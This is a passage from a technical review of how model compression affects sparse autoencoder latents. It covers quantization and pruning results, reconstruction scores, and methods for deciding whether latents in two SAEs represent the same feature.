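| 4 bits | 14.5% | 37.7% | +371.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

Latents mostly blur before they fail. At 6 bits, nearly half of Gemma's active latents were degraded and none were damaged.

As a control, Duan compared the uncompressed model with itself, and every active latent had a correlation of 1 to six decimal places. This rules out certain errors in the code. But two identical runs are bound to agree, so the control doesn't show how many latents a harmless change would push below 0.9. Yeung's work suggests very few, since computing GPT-2's activations in a less precise number format, as many pipelines do to save time, left an average correlation of 0.998.

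The survival rate depends heavily on the layer where the SAE is applied. At 6 bits, 62.4% of Pythia's latents survived at layer 4 and 99.95% at layer 2, a difference that a single rate for the whole model would not show. Rounding errors from each layer probably accumulate in the residual stream, so later layers receive more of them.

### Better perplexity, degraded latents

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved by 5.6% while 18.7% of its active latents fell below 0.9. Duan concludes that a compression level chosen by perplexity alone could seem harmless, or even beneficial, and still change much of what an SAE extracts from the model.

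The improvement was between 6.3% and 6.7% in all five samples of text that Duan tried, and the rounding errors at 7 bits were of the expected size. But the uncompressed model was already performing poorly. Its perplexity was 458 when Duan cut the text into separate blocks of 256 tokens, and 46 with overlapping windows of up to 2,048 tokens. Even 46 is high for a model of this size on Wikipedia text, which suggests that something in the set-up kept the model from working normally. At 6 bits, perplexity rose by 4.0% with separate blocks but fell by 3.5% with overlapping windows. Small changes from such a baseline may be weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

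"Degraded" also implies harm, but the test measures any departure from the original. If rounding improved the model's predictions, the activation changes behind the improvement would lower the correlations too. The result supports the narrower claim that similar perplexity does not guarantee similar latents. It does not show that the altered latents made the model worse or harder to control, and Duan names causal tests as the next step.

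The figure of 18.7% also depends on the cut-off. Duan varied the cut-off only for Pythia at 6 bits, where survival fell from 80.1% at a cut-off of 0.80 to 73.1% at 0.85, 62.4% at 0.90 and 44.4% at 0.95. Three random samples of tokens gave rates between 63.0% and 64.4%, so the choice of cut-off affects the rate far more than sampling error does.

For Gemma, the median correlations give a rough check on how much the survival rate depends on the cut-off. At 7 bits the median was 0.950, so a cut-off of 0.95 would raise the share of latents below it from 18.7% to about half, while a cut-off of 0.5 would reduce it to zero. At 6 bits the median was 0.903, almost exactly at the cut-off, which makes the 51.3% survival rate especially sensitive to that choice. The medians, which don't depend on a cut-off, fall from 0.971 at 8 bits to 0.950, 0.903, 0.778 and 0.451 at 4 bits, so the overall decline is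 real even though the survival rate at any one step depends partly on the cut-off chosen.

### Which latents survive

Duan found that a latent's fate is largely predictable from the uncompressed model. A logistic regression received four statistics for each latent: how rarely it fires, its mean activation, its peak activation, and the ratio of peak to mean. It predicted survival at 6 bits with an AUC of 0.92 for Pythia and 0.97 for Gemma. (AUC is the chance that the predictor ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, so 0.5 is guessing.)

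Peak activation was the best single predictor of survival. Among the quarter of latents with the lowest peaks, 13% survived in Pythia and 5% in Gemma, compared with 96% and 92% among the quarter with the highest peaks.

The noise formula gives a likely reason. If rounding adds a similar amount of noise to every latent, those with the strongest signals keep the highest correlations. Yeung's study of retrained SAEs also found that features with stronger activations were more likely to survive, although there the mean activation predicted survival better than the peak.

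The regression's individual coefficients are less meaningful than its predictions. Rarity has the largest coefficient, with rarer latents surviving better, but Duan warns that the predictors are correlated. Three of the four are exactly dependent, because all four enter as logarithms and the logarithm of peak over mean equals the logarithm of the peak minus the logarithm of the mean. The regression therefore cannot separate the effects of those three, though its predictions are unaffected.

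Duan also pruned both models, setting the smallest weights to zero until perplexity roughly matched the 6-bit versions. This removed 17.5% of the targeted weights in Pythia and about 16% in Gemma. After pruning, 61.0% of Pythia's active latents and 38.6% of Gemma's stayed above the cut-off. The latents that failed were largely the same ones that had failed under rounding. The overlap between the two sets (the number of latents in both divided by the number in either) was 0.86 for Pythia and 0.79 for Gemma. Unrelated sets of the same sizes would have overlaps of about 0.24 and 0.37.

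Duan interprets this as a shared vulnerability to compression. But if weak latents fail under almost any disturbance, a list of lost latents may reflect the SAE more than what the bottleneck discards. A useful control would add random noise to the original activations, with the same average size as the change the bottleneck makes, and check which latents fail. Only latents that fail under the bottleneck but not under the noise would be evidence of an effect specific to that bottleneck.

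### Whether an old SAE still works on a compressed model

Training SAEs is expensive, so some researchers have asked a more practical question: can people who already have an SAE for the original model go on using it after compression? Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half the weights in the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B with a method called Wanda, which scores each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input. They then compared the original SAEs with new ones trained on the pruned models. For layer 12 of Gemma, the SAEs explained these shares of the variance in the pruned model's activations:

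| Where the SAE reads | Original SAE | New SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.867 | 0.883 |
| Attention output | 0.802 | 0.859 |
| Feed-forward output | 0.631 | 0.750 |

The original SAE lost little on the residual stream but considerably more on the feed-forward output. The residual stream sums the contributions of many layers, which may dilute the damage to any one of them.

The new SAEs are an imperfect baseline, because the original SAE did better on some other measures. When Gupte and colleagues (2025) replaced the pruned model's residual stream with an SAE's reconstruction, the original SAE preserved the model's predictions slightly better than the new one (0.989 against 0.978, where 1 is perfect). The new SAE may have had less thorough training. If so, the gaps in the table understate what the original SAE lost.

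A follow-up with more models and pruning methods explains when a frozen SAE should keep working. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, start from a bound on the SAE's reconstruction error. Let f be the SAE, x the original activation and x + δ the activation after pruning. If moving the input by some distance never moves the SAE's output by more than L times that distance, then

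‖(x + δ) − f(x + δ)‖ ≤ ‖x − f(x)‖ + (1 + L)‖δ‖

The new error is at most the old error, plus the shift in the activation, plus the SAE's response to that shift. The only term that depends on the pruning method is δ. For a layer with input x_in and a change ΔW in its weights, the average squared shift is

ε² = E‖ΔW x_in‖² = Σᵢ λᵢ ‖ΔW vᵢ‖²

where the vᵢ are the principal directions of the layer's inputs and λᵢ is the average squared size of the input along each. The authors call ε² the perturbation energy. A change to the weights does the most damage along directions in which the inputs are large.

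Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, regardless of how large their inputs are. Suppose one weight is 0.1 with a typical input of 10, and another is 0.2 with a typical input of 1. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.1 weight, which changes the output by 1, whereas Wanda removes the 0.2 weight, which changes it by 0.2. SparseGPT also accounts for correlations between inputs, so it comes closest of the three to minimising ε².

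The next table shows results for the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B with half the weights removed. The last two columns come from tests in which researchers switch off selected latents. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures whether this stops a classifier from using an irrelevant cue, such as gender when predicting profession. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether switching off the latents for one class harms recognition of only that class.

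| Model | Variance explained | Predictions preserved | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0.876 | 0.989 | 0.305 | 0.042 |
| Magnitude pruning | 0.778 | 0.964 | 0.130 | 0.009 |
| Wanda | 0.851 | 0.989 | 0.240 | 0.030 |
| SparseGPT | 0.828 | 0.987 | 0.210 | 0.026 |

After magnitude pruning, the SAE's reconstruction still preserved most of the model's predictions, but SCR fell by 57% and TPP by 79%. The reconstruction score averages over all latents, so it can stay high even when individual latents no longer work as they did before pruning.

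The theory fits the gap between magnitude pruning and the other two methods, whose ε² was roughly half as large. It fits less well elsewhere. SparseGPT had the lowest ε² in every part of the model, but Wanda did better on most of the measures in the table. The middle layers had the lowest ε² but were damaged the most. Gupte and colleagues (2026) attribute this to damage from earlier layers, which a layer-by-layer ε² does not include.

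The bound also needs a finite L, which the Gemma SAEs don't have because their activation function, JumpReLU, outputs zero up to a threshold and then jumps to the full value. An arbitrarily small shift can therefore switch a latent on, so the formula is useful as intuition for these SAEs but doesn't guarantee the bound.

Reconstruction scores can make compression look harmless. *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, ran public SAEs on Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B with weights in 8-bit and 4-bit formats. At 4 bits, the fraction of variance that the SAE failed to explain rose only from 0.0035 to 0.0038 for the smaller model and from 0.0042 to 0.0044 for the larger, even though compression had shifted the activations by more than the SAE's own reconstruction error.

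This doesn't contradict Duan's results, because the models, rounding methods and quantities measured all differ. The LessWrong analysis tests whether the SAE can rebuild the compressed model's vector, regardless of which latents it uses. If compression turned the vector for every French sentence into the vector for a Spanish one, the SAE could still rebuild it perfectly. The author notes that the analysis did not compare latents.

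An unexplained share as low as 0.4% can be misleading, because an SAE can get an excellent total score by reproducing a few enormous values. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes vision models in which a single direction accounted for 96% of the variance. The SAE left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but 34% of the variance in what the paper calls "content". Whether this happened with Gemma 3 is unknown. If it did, the score would stay flat under compression even if most latents changed.

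### Reading images with a language model's SAE

Researchers can also run a language model's own SAEs on the image tokens a connector outputs. The vision encoder's activations lie in a different space from the language model's, so, unlike in the design above, there is no original activation to correlate with. Researchers can only check whether the latents that fire after the connector match the image.

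In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected the CLIP vision encoder to an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B through a linear adapter, and trained only the adapter. Like LLaVA's connector, the adapter widens each vector and is not a bottleneck. Because the language model was frozen, it could not develop new features for images.

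They ran the Gemma SAEs on the 256 image tokens at every layer and measured the reconstruction error, the share of latents that fired, and whether the latents matched the image. For the third measurement, they excluded latents that fire on too many inputs, took the three most active remaining latents for each image, and asked GPT-4o whether any of those latents' text descriptions strongly matched something in the image. They used text with similar content as a comparison.

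In the early layers, the SAEs reconstructed image tokens poorly and activated too many latents. All three measures converged at around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the adapter's output is poorly aligned with the language model's early layers. One weakness is that the SAEs came from the base version of Gemma, not the instruction-tuned one, but this cannot explain the difference between image and text tokens.

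This experiment also shows how a frozen SAE can make information seem lost when it wasn't. The image tokens come before the question, and each token can draw only on earlier ones, so everything they contain about the picture at layer 18 came through the adapter. By the data processing inequality, that information was already in the image tokens when they entered the language model. The early SAEs missed it because it was not yet in a form they could detect.

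Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained the connector to produce vectors that the SAEs can read. Their method, VISTA, adds the SAE's reconstruction error to the usual training loss:

L = L_CE + (1/|M|) Σ_{l∈M} ‖SAE_l(e_l) − e_l‖²

Here L_CE is the loss for predicting the correct text, e_l is an image token's activation at layer l, and M is the set of layers where the constraint applies. The vision encoder, the language model and the SAEs stay frozen.

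Without the extra term, Kravets and colleagues found the same late convergence in two Gemma models. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the image tokens never converged with text at any depth, so late alignment is not a general property of language models. With the extra term, the image tokens matched text from the first layer in every model. This was expected, since training minimised the same error that the researchers measured.

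The other evidence is more independent. With the DINOv2 vision encoder and the smaller Gemma model, the share of images with a matching latent description roughly tripled. The researchers also edited 100 photographs inside the model by subtracting a latent's decoder direction from the patches that showed an object, or by adding the direction for a different object. A judge model scored the resulting image descriptions from 0 to 2. Removal scored 1.43 with VISTA and 0.22 without it, and replacement scored 1.46 with VISTA and 0.06 without it. The text latents therefore influenced how the language model described the image.

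The choice of vision encoder affected where the latents fired. The token that most strongly activated an object's latent lay on that object 93% of the time with DINOv2 but only 20% of the time with CLIP, so a CLIP latent for "cat" would often fire most strongly on background. A study that compared features patch by patch before and after a CLIP connector could therefore count many features as lost when they had only moved to another patch.

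VISTA changes the connector to suit the SAE, so it does not show how many visual features an ordinary connector preserves. The constraint slightly lowered the smaller Gemma model's scores on standard image benchmarks, though it improved most of LLaMA's.

### New features, shifts and changes of scale

A frozen SAE can detect features that are lost or blurred by compression, but it has no latents for features that arise only afterward. These new features activate unrelated latents if they overlap with existing directions, and otherwise they end up in the reconstruction error. Kravets and colleagues point out a similar limit for images. A text SAE covers only concepts that the language model already represents, and a rare visual concept may activate a broader latent instead.

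Shifts in the activations also cause false readings. If compression adds the same vector d to every activation, the input to a latent with encoder direction w changes by w·d on every token. Depending on the sign of w·d, the latent may start firing on inputs where it was silent or stop firing on inputs where it was active. No information is lost, because subtracting d would restore the original activations.

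A change of scale can have the same effect. Suppose two latents each fire only when the activation's projection onto their direction exceeds 1, and each outputs the excess. For latent A, the projection never exceeds 1.8. For latent B, it is 4, 6, 8 and 10 on four tokens out of 1,000 and zero on the rest. Suppose also that compression halves every activation vector.

| | Output before | Output after | Correlation |
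|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | at most 0.8 | always 0 | undefined, counted as lost |
| Latent B | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.998 |

Both features are as easy to read as before if the vector is doubled first, but one shows up as lost in the test. Weak latents are again the ones at risk. A TopK SAE with b_pre = 0 and no other encoder bias would avoid this, because halving the vector doesn't change which latents rank highest.

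Researchers can check for both effects by fitting a simple correction on separate tokens. They shift and rescale the compressed activations to match the mean and spread of the originals, then run the frozen SAE again. If many latents return, compression had moved the activations without removing those features. A full linear map from the compressed activations to the originals can correct more complex changes, and it would also allow the test for bottlenecks whose output has a different width. With this map, however, the survival rate counts the features that can still be recovered linearly, rather than those that remain where later layers would read them.

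## Deciding whether two latents are the same feature

A frozen SAE can compare activations from before and after the bottleneck only if both lie in the same space, and it has no latents for features that appear only after compression. A researcher can avoid both limits by training a second SAE on the activations from after the bottleneck, but then has to work out which latents in the two SAEs represent the same feature.

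Latents can't be matched by index, because their order within an SAE is arbitrary. Swapping latents 17 and 4,210, along with their weights, leaves every reconstruction the same, so nothing makes two training runs put the latent for French text at the same index. The decoder directions may also have different numbers of entries, in which case they have no dot product. In multi-head latent attention, a decoder direction from before the bottleneck has as many entries as the layer is wide, while one from after it may have only 512.

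### Carrying a direction through the bottleneck

Suppose first that the bottleneck is linear, so that it multiplies the activation h by a matrix W. Let zⱼ and dⱼ be the activation and decoder direction of latent j in the before-SAE, and z′ₖ and d′ₖ the same for latent k in the after-SAE. The before-SAE writes h as a sum of terms zⱼdⱼ, plus a constant and an error, so

Wh = Σⱼ zⱼ(Wdⱼ) + W(constant + error)

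After the bottleneck, latent j contributes along Wdⱼ. This is the vector to compare with an after-direction:

cos(Wdⱼ, d′ₖ) = (Wdⱼ · d′ₖ) / (‖Wdⱼ‖ ‖d′ₖ‖)

The cosine ignores length, so it can still be 1 when W shrinks dⱼ to a hundredth of its size. A study should therefore also report ‖Wdⱼ‖/‖dⱼ‖. If Wdⱼ is zero, the bottleneck has removed the direction, leaving nothing to match.

Angles before the bottleneck are a poor guide to angles after it. The directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if W keeps only the second coordinate, they become 0.1 and −0.1, which point in opposite directions. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) uses this construction to show that nearly parallel decoder directions can have opposite effects on a model's output. Perpendicular directions can also become identical. If W adds the two coordinates,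 (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become 1.

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) distinguishes an SAE's encoder directions, which detect features, from its decoder directions, which represent them. W maps decoder directions from the before-side to the after-side, while Wᵀ maps encoder directions back, because an after-latent with encoder direction u receives the input u·(Wh), which equals (Wᵀu)·h. If before-latent j has decoder direction dⱼ, each unit of its activation changes the after-latent's input by u·(Wdⱼ). *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar product of decoder and encoder weights, without W, as a transition operator between the latents of two layers.

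A fixed cosine cut-off is easier to pass by chance when the bottleneck is narrower, because two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n in magnitude. This is about 0.04 for 768 dimensions and 0.125 for 64.

### Nonlinear bottlenecks

If the bottleneck f is nonlinear, we can replace W near an activation h with the Jacobian J(h), the matrix of partial derivatives of f at h. A small change δ in h changes the output by about J(h)δ, so we use J(h)dⱼ instead of Wdⱼ, but J(h)dⱼ differs from token to token.

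Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, computed such slopes for SAEs on both sides of a feed-forward layer. They decode the before-latents into an activation vector, pass it through the layer, and encode the result with the after-SAE. The entry for a pair of latents is then

Jₖⱼ = ∂z′ₖ / ∂zⱼ

For a layer with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, *SCALAR* (2025) reproduces their formula:

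J = (W′_enc W₂) · φ′ · (W₁ W_dec)

Each entry of a token's matrix is computed by multiplying a before-latent's decoder direction by the first weight matrix, then by the slopes φ′ of the nonlinearity on that token, then by the second weight matrix, and taking the dot product with an after-latent's encoder direction. With 32,000 latents on each side, the full matrix has about a billion entries per token. A TopK SAE with k = 32 has only 32 active latents per side, which leaves 1,024 entries to compute.

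The restriction to active latents is also a limitation, because a larger change could switch on a latent that is currently silent, and the Jacobian describes only small changes. For example, the function F(x) = x + Kx³ has slope 1 at x = 0 whatever the value of K, but removing a contribution of 1 from x there changes the output by −1 − K, not the −1 that the slope predicts. Farnik and colleagues found that the map between their latents was close to linear, which makes the Jacobian a reasonable proxy in their case. But they trained the two SAEs jointly, with a penalty on the size of the Jacobian's entries, so the result may not carry over to ordinary SAEs or to other kinds of bottleneck.

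Two latents can also have a large entry when they represent different features, because a large entry shows only that one latent helps to produce the other. For example, a latent for "Paris" might raise a later latent for "France".

### Three measures of similarity

Suvorikova and colleagues set out three measures for SAEs trained at the same place in a model. All three are cosines, but of different objects. With decoder directions scaled to length 1 and E denoting an average over tokens, they are:

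- **Decoder similarity:** s_dec = dⱼ · d′ₖ
- **Co-activation:** s_act = E[zⱼz′ₖ] / √(E[zⱼ²] E[z′ₖ²])
- **Similarity of effects:** s_out = E[eⱼ · e′ₖ] / √(E‖eⱼ‖² E‖e′ₖ‖²)

Here eⱼ = F(h − zⱼdⱼ) − F(h) is the change in the model's output when a researcher ablates latent j.

Comparing decoder directions across a bottleneck requires using Wdⱼ in place of dⱼ. Co-activation can be measured whatever the two widths are, as long as the same tokens are used on both sides. Comparing the latents' effects requires a common output, but the latents don't have to be in the same space.

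Co-activation differs from the Pearson correlation in the frozen-SAE studies because it doesn't subtract each latent's average activation. Two unrelated latents that each fire at strength 1 on a quarter of tokens have a Pearson correlation of 0 but a co-activation of 0.25. If each fires on only one token in a thousand, the co-activation is 0.001 and the difference hardly matters.

Decoder similarity and co-activation can disagree completely, as Suvorikova and colleagues proved in November 2026. Their proof uses two small examples in which the SAE reconstructs every activation exactly:

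- Every activation lies along one direction g, with varying strength. One latent fires when the strength is at most 2, another when it is above 2, and both have g as their decoder direction. Their decoder similarity is 1 and their co-activation is 0.
- Every activation is an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions. One latent covers each direction, and the two always fire together at the same strength. Their decoder similarity is 0 and their co-activation is 1.

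The measures also disagree in practice. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs from different seeds on a tiny language model. With a cut-off of 0.7, about 1% of latents matched a latent in another SAE by decoder similarity, and about 30% matched one by co-activation. Chance overlap was unusually high because each SAE had 64 latents with 16 active at a time. Still, the gap is large enough that readers can't interpret a survival rate unless the study names its measure.

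Co-activation seems the better starting point for a claim about survival, since a feature is a property of the input and co-activation tests whether two latents respond to the same inputs. However, it cannot separate features that always occur together in the test text, and its results depend on that text. For the same five SAEs, 30.9% of latents had a counterpart on stories about animals and 28.7% on stories about families.

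Effects add a stricter requirement. If the output depends linearly on the activation, with a constant Jacobian J, then

s_out = s_act × cos(Jdⱼ, Jd′ₖ)

Two latents count as the same feature only if they fire together and push the output the same way. The similarity of their effects can never exceed their co-activation.

### Choosing partners

Once researchers have a similarity score for every pair of latents, they need a rule for deciding which ones to match. In this made-up example, A, B and C are latents before a bottleneck and P, Q and R are latents after it.

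| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

**Nearest neighbour** matches each before-latent to its most similar after-latent. A and B both match P, and C matches R. With a similarity cut-off of 0.9, two of the three before-latents count as surviving. Several before-latents can match the same after-latent, so this method can hide a merger. Matching each after-latent to its most similar before-latent instead can give a different result.

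**Mutual nearest neighbour** keeps a pair only if each latent is the other's best match. P's best match is A, so A survives and B counts as lost, even though B's similarity to P is 0.92.

**One-to-one assignment** uses the pairing with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. Here the best pairing is A with Q, B with P and C with R, for a total of 1.87. With the same cut-off, only B survives. A counts as lost because its best match, P, is paired with B.

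Mutual nearest neighbour and one-to-one assignment both give a survival rate of one in three here, but they count different latents as surviving. One-to-one assignment also pairs C with a latent even though C has no good match, so its results mean little without a cut-off.

### When one latent becomes several

All three rules look for a single partner, which fails when a latent splits. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with one latent for tokens starting with a capital L and another for tokens starting with a small l. Suppose that one latent covers both cases before compression, firing at strength 1 on 1,000 tokens, and that afterwards two latents cover 500 tokens each. The parent's co-activation with either half is

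500 / √(1,000 × 500) = √½ ≈ 0.71

With a cut-off of 0.9 the feature counts as lost, although the after-SAE still responds to every one of the 1,000 tokens.

Suvorikova and colleagues show that a child latent with a share s of its parent's energy (mean squared activation) has a co-activation of √s with the parent. A child needs at least 81% of the energy to pass the 0.9 threshold, so even a feature that splits 80–20 counts as lost.

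Asymmetric measures can reveal when one latent has split into several. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner et al., 2024) uses two such measures to compare latents in neighbouring layers. Sufficiency is how often the later latent fires when the earlier one does, and necessity is how often the earlier latent fires when the later one does. If a latent splits evenly into two, each half has a sufficiency of 0.5 and a necessity of 1. If two equally common latents that never fire together merge into one, each has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0.5. In one of the paper's examples, a latent for the word "evidence" in several contexts led to a later latent for evidence in court.

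Optimal transport drops the requirement of a single partner. Suvorikova and colleagues give each latent a mass equal to its share of the total energy, aⱼ before and bₖ after, and look for the cheapest way to move the masses from one dictionary to the other. The plan P says how much mass goes from latent j to latent k:

minimise Σⱼₖ cⱼₖPⱼₖ, with Σₖ Pⱼₖ = aⱼ and Σⱼ Pⱼₖ = bₖ

The cost is cⱼₖ = 2(1 − s_act), which is 0 for identical activation patterns and 2 for latents that never fire together. If the dictionaries are the same size and the latents within each have equal mass, the method reduces to one-to-one assignment.

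If the latents in the L example are matched on their own, the only possible transport plan sends half of the parent's mass to each child. This shows the split, whereas a one-partner rule would show a poor match and a leftover latent. But each pair's similarity is still 0.71, so the parent's survival is again zero if a researcher counts only mass that moves between latents with a similarity of at least 0.9. Transport is better for finding the group. The researcher can then add the two children's activations and compare the sum with the parent's, which gives a co-activation of 1.

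Real latents can overlap partially in both directions. Suvorikova and colleagues found a latent in each of two of the tiny model's SAEs that responded to words such as "mom" and "dad". On the family stories, 98.75% of one latent's mass went to the other, but this made up only 54.76% of the mass the other received. The percentage that counts as "survival" depends on which SAE comes first.

Several choices affect the result:

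- All the mass has to arrive somewhere. If a feature disappears, its mass moves to unrelated latents at a high cost, so the place to look for losses is the cost. A variant called unbalanced transport relaxes this constraint.
- In a full dictionary, many latents compete for the same mass, so the neat fractions of the L example need not appear.
- Suvorikova and colleagues add a term, weighted by a number ε, that spreads the mass out and makes the plan unique. When they compared an SAE with itself, 99.8% of the mass stayed in place at ε = 0.10 but only 68.8% at ε = 0.30. At the higher setting, two identical dictionaries had a cost of about 0.38 instead of zero, against about 1.0 for different seeds. Any cost needs this self-comparison beside it.

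Weak latents can still matter after weighting by energy. In their larger experiments, on three models with 3,072 or 6,144 latents per SAE, the latents holding the bottom 10% of the energy produced 28–40% of the cost.

### Absorption

Absorption is harder to spot than splitting. Chanin and colleagues studied an SAE latent in Gemma-2-2B that seemed to detect tokens starting with S. It did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word. A separate latent for "short" fired instead, and its decoder direction included a small component of the "starts with S" direction. When they removed this component, ablating the latent no longer had much effect on the model's spelling.

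The sparsity penalty causes absorption. Every "short" token starts with S, so representing both features separately takes two active latents. If the "short" latent's decoder includes both directions, one active latent is enough and the reconstruction stays the same. For perpendicular features of strength 1, the L1 penalty falls from 2 to √2. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and varying the SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

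Their toy model shows how badly absorption can mislead a before-and-after comparison. A general feature is on for 25% of inputs, and a specific feature is on for 5%, always together with the general one. Suppose the before-SAE represents them separately and the after-SAE absorbs the general feature into the specific latent. Using the formulas of Suvorikova and colleagues, with both features at strength 1, the similarities are:

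| Before | After | Decoder similarity | Co-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General latent | General latent, silent when the specific feature is on | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Specific latent | Latent for both features together | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct exactly the same activations, so nothing was lost. But with a cut-off of 0.9, decoder similarity suggests that the general feature survived and the specific one was lost, and co-activation suggests the opposite.

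Without the ε term, and with only these four latents, the transport plan sends 80% of the general latent's mass to its counterpart and 20% to the absorbing latent. That 20% equals the share of the general latent's energy that the absorbing latent took over. In a full dictionary, such a split only suggests absorption. A linear probe for the general feature, trained on the after-activations, is a more direct check because it doesn't depend on how an SAE splits features among its latents.

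### Tracking latents across layers

Most of the evidence on these matching methods comes from SAEs trained on different layers of one model, where the widths are equal and the same tokens pass through both layers.

Balcells and colleagues compared neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small on 10 million tokens. They counted a latent as passed through if some latent in the next layer had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.95 with it. Some latents had long chains of matches, such as one for the word "panic" that continued through the first several layers. But more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and this share rose to 80% in later layers.

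The cut-off is so strict that every split counts as a disappearance, so these figures overstate how much the model discards. Balcells and colleagues also took the latents whose necessity was below 0.4 with every latent in the next layer, and checked whether the missing features were in the next SAE's reconstruction error. They found no sign of this. They suggest that such features may have split or merged, but a clean split would give a necessity of 1, so merging is more likely.

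#### SAE Match

SAE Match compares latents using only the SAEs' weights, so it needs no text. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) used it in *Mechanistic Permutability* to match latents across the layers of Gemma 2. It looks for the one-to-one assignment with the smallest total squared difference between the weights of paired latents.

These SAEs use JumpReLU, so each latent has a threshold θ below which it outputs zero. Before matching, Balagansky and colleagues fold the threshold into the weights:

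W′_enc = W_enc/θ,  b′_enc = b_enc/θ,  W′_dec = θW_dec,  θ′ = 1

Folding multiplies each latent's decoder vector d by that latent's threshold θ and divides its activation by θ, so the SAE's output doesn't change. The folded vector θd is the smallest contribution the latent can make when it is active. Suppose two latents both have the decoder vector (1, 0), but their thresholds are 2 and 5. The squared distance between their decoder vectors is 0 before folding and (5 − 2)² = 9 after.

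Folding improved the matches, both in how often paired latents fired together and in how similar a language model judged their descriptions to be. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this to the growth of activation vectors with depth, which the thresholds track. That explanation is incomplete for the decoder weights. For unit decoder directions, the total squared difference is

Σθⱼ² + Σθ′ₖ² − 2Σ θⱼθ′ₖ cos(dⱼ, d′ₖ)

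where the last sum runs over the chosen pairs. The first two sums are the same for every assignment, and multiplying all the thresholds in one layer by a constant doesn't change which assignment is best. The benefit must come from differences between latents in the same layer, or from the encoder weights. Folding shrinks the encoder's share of the error, and matching on encoder weights alone worked poorly, while decoder weights alone did about as well as both together.

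Before layer 10, the judge rated almost no pairs as having the same meaning, and the share rose after that. Balagansky and colleagues mainly blame the SAEs for the poor early matches. In the first five layers, the average number of active latents per token varied between 59 and 141, and choosing SAEs with more similar sparsity improved the results. Uneven sparsity can't easily explain the poor matches in layers 5 to 9, where the number stayed between 68 and 73. They also suggest that latents in early layers may mix several meanings, which would make the descriptions unreliable.

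Matched latents kept noticeably similar meanings for about five layers when matching started from layers 10, 12 and 20. Chaining the matches between neighbouring layers worked over short distances, but over longer ones its results diverged from those of direct matching.

Sparsity also mattered when Balagansky and colleagues compared a single pair of layers. They tried five sparsity levels at layers 20 and 21, using the matched latents to predict the later layer's activations. The predictions were best with about 70 active latents per token. With fewer, the SAEs captured too little of the activation, and with more than 100, the matches became noisy. A before-and-after study should therefore match the sparsity of its two SAEs and report results at more than one level. Otherwise, a difference between the dictionaries may look like a loss of features.

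#### Semantic optimal transport

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, also use optimal transport, but they move mass between tokens instead of between latents. They describe each latent by the 500 tokens on which it fires most strongly, weighted by activation. To compare latents from layers A and B, they represent all of these tokens by their activation vectors at layer A. The distance between latents i and j is the lowest cost of turning one weighted set of vectors into the other:

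D(i, j) = min over π of Σ π_pq ‖h_p − h_q‖

Here π_pq is the mass that moves from token p to token q, and h_p is token p's activation vector at layer A. Each latent's match is its nearest neighbour by this distance.

Two latents can be close even if they never fire on the same token, as long as the tokens they fire on have similar vectors. The method also works when the widths differ. For a bottleneck, a researcher could represent the tokens of both dictionaries by their activations before the bottleneck, provided that each activation after the bottleneck belongs to one token.

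Cao and colleagues tested 100 latents per setting against their own versions of SAE Match and Feature Flow. Feature Flow picks the nearest neighbour by decoder cosine similarity. A language model described each latent, then judged whether the two descriptions in each pair were similar. The table gives the percentage of pairs the model judged similar.

| Model and layers | Semantic transport | Feature Flow | SAE Match |
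|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

Semantic transport had the highest score in every setting, but the margins on GPT-2 were small except over the longest distance. Even the best method found a similar partner in distant layers for at most about a third of latents. The other features may have disappeared, or the method may have missed them.

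The judging also somewhat favours semantic transport, because the judge worked from descriptions based on the tokens that activate each latent, the same information semantic transport uses for matching. When Cao and colleagues replaced latents with their matches and measured the effect on the SAE's reconstruction, the three methods gave almost identical results. For layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, the share of variance explained was 0.9866 or 0.9867 for all three.

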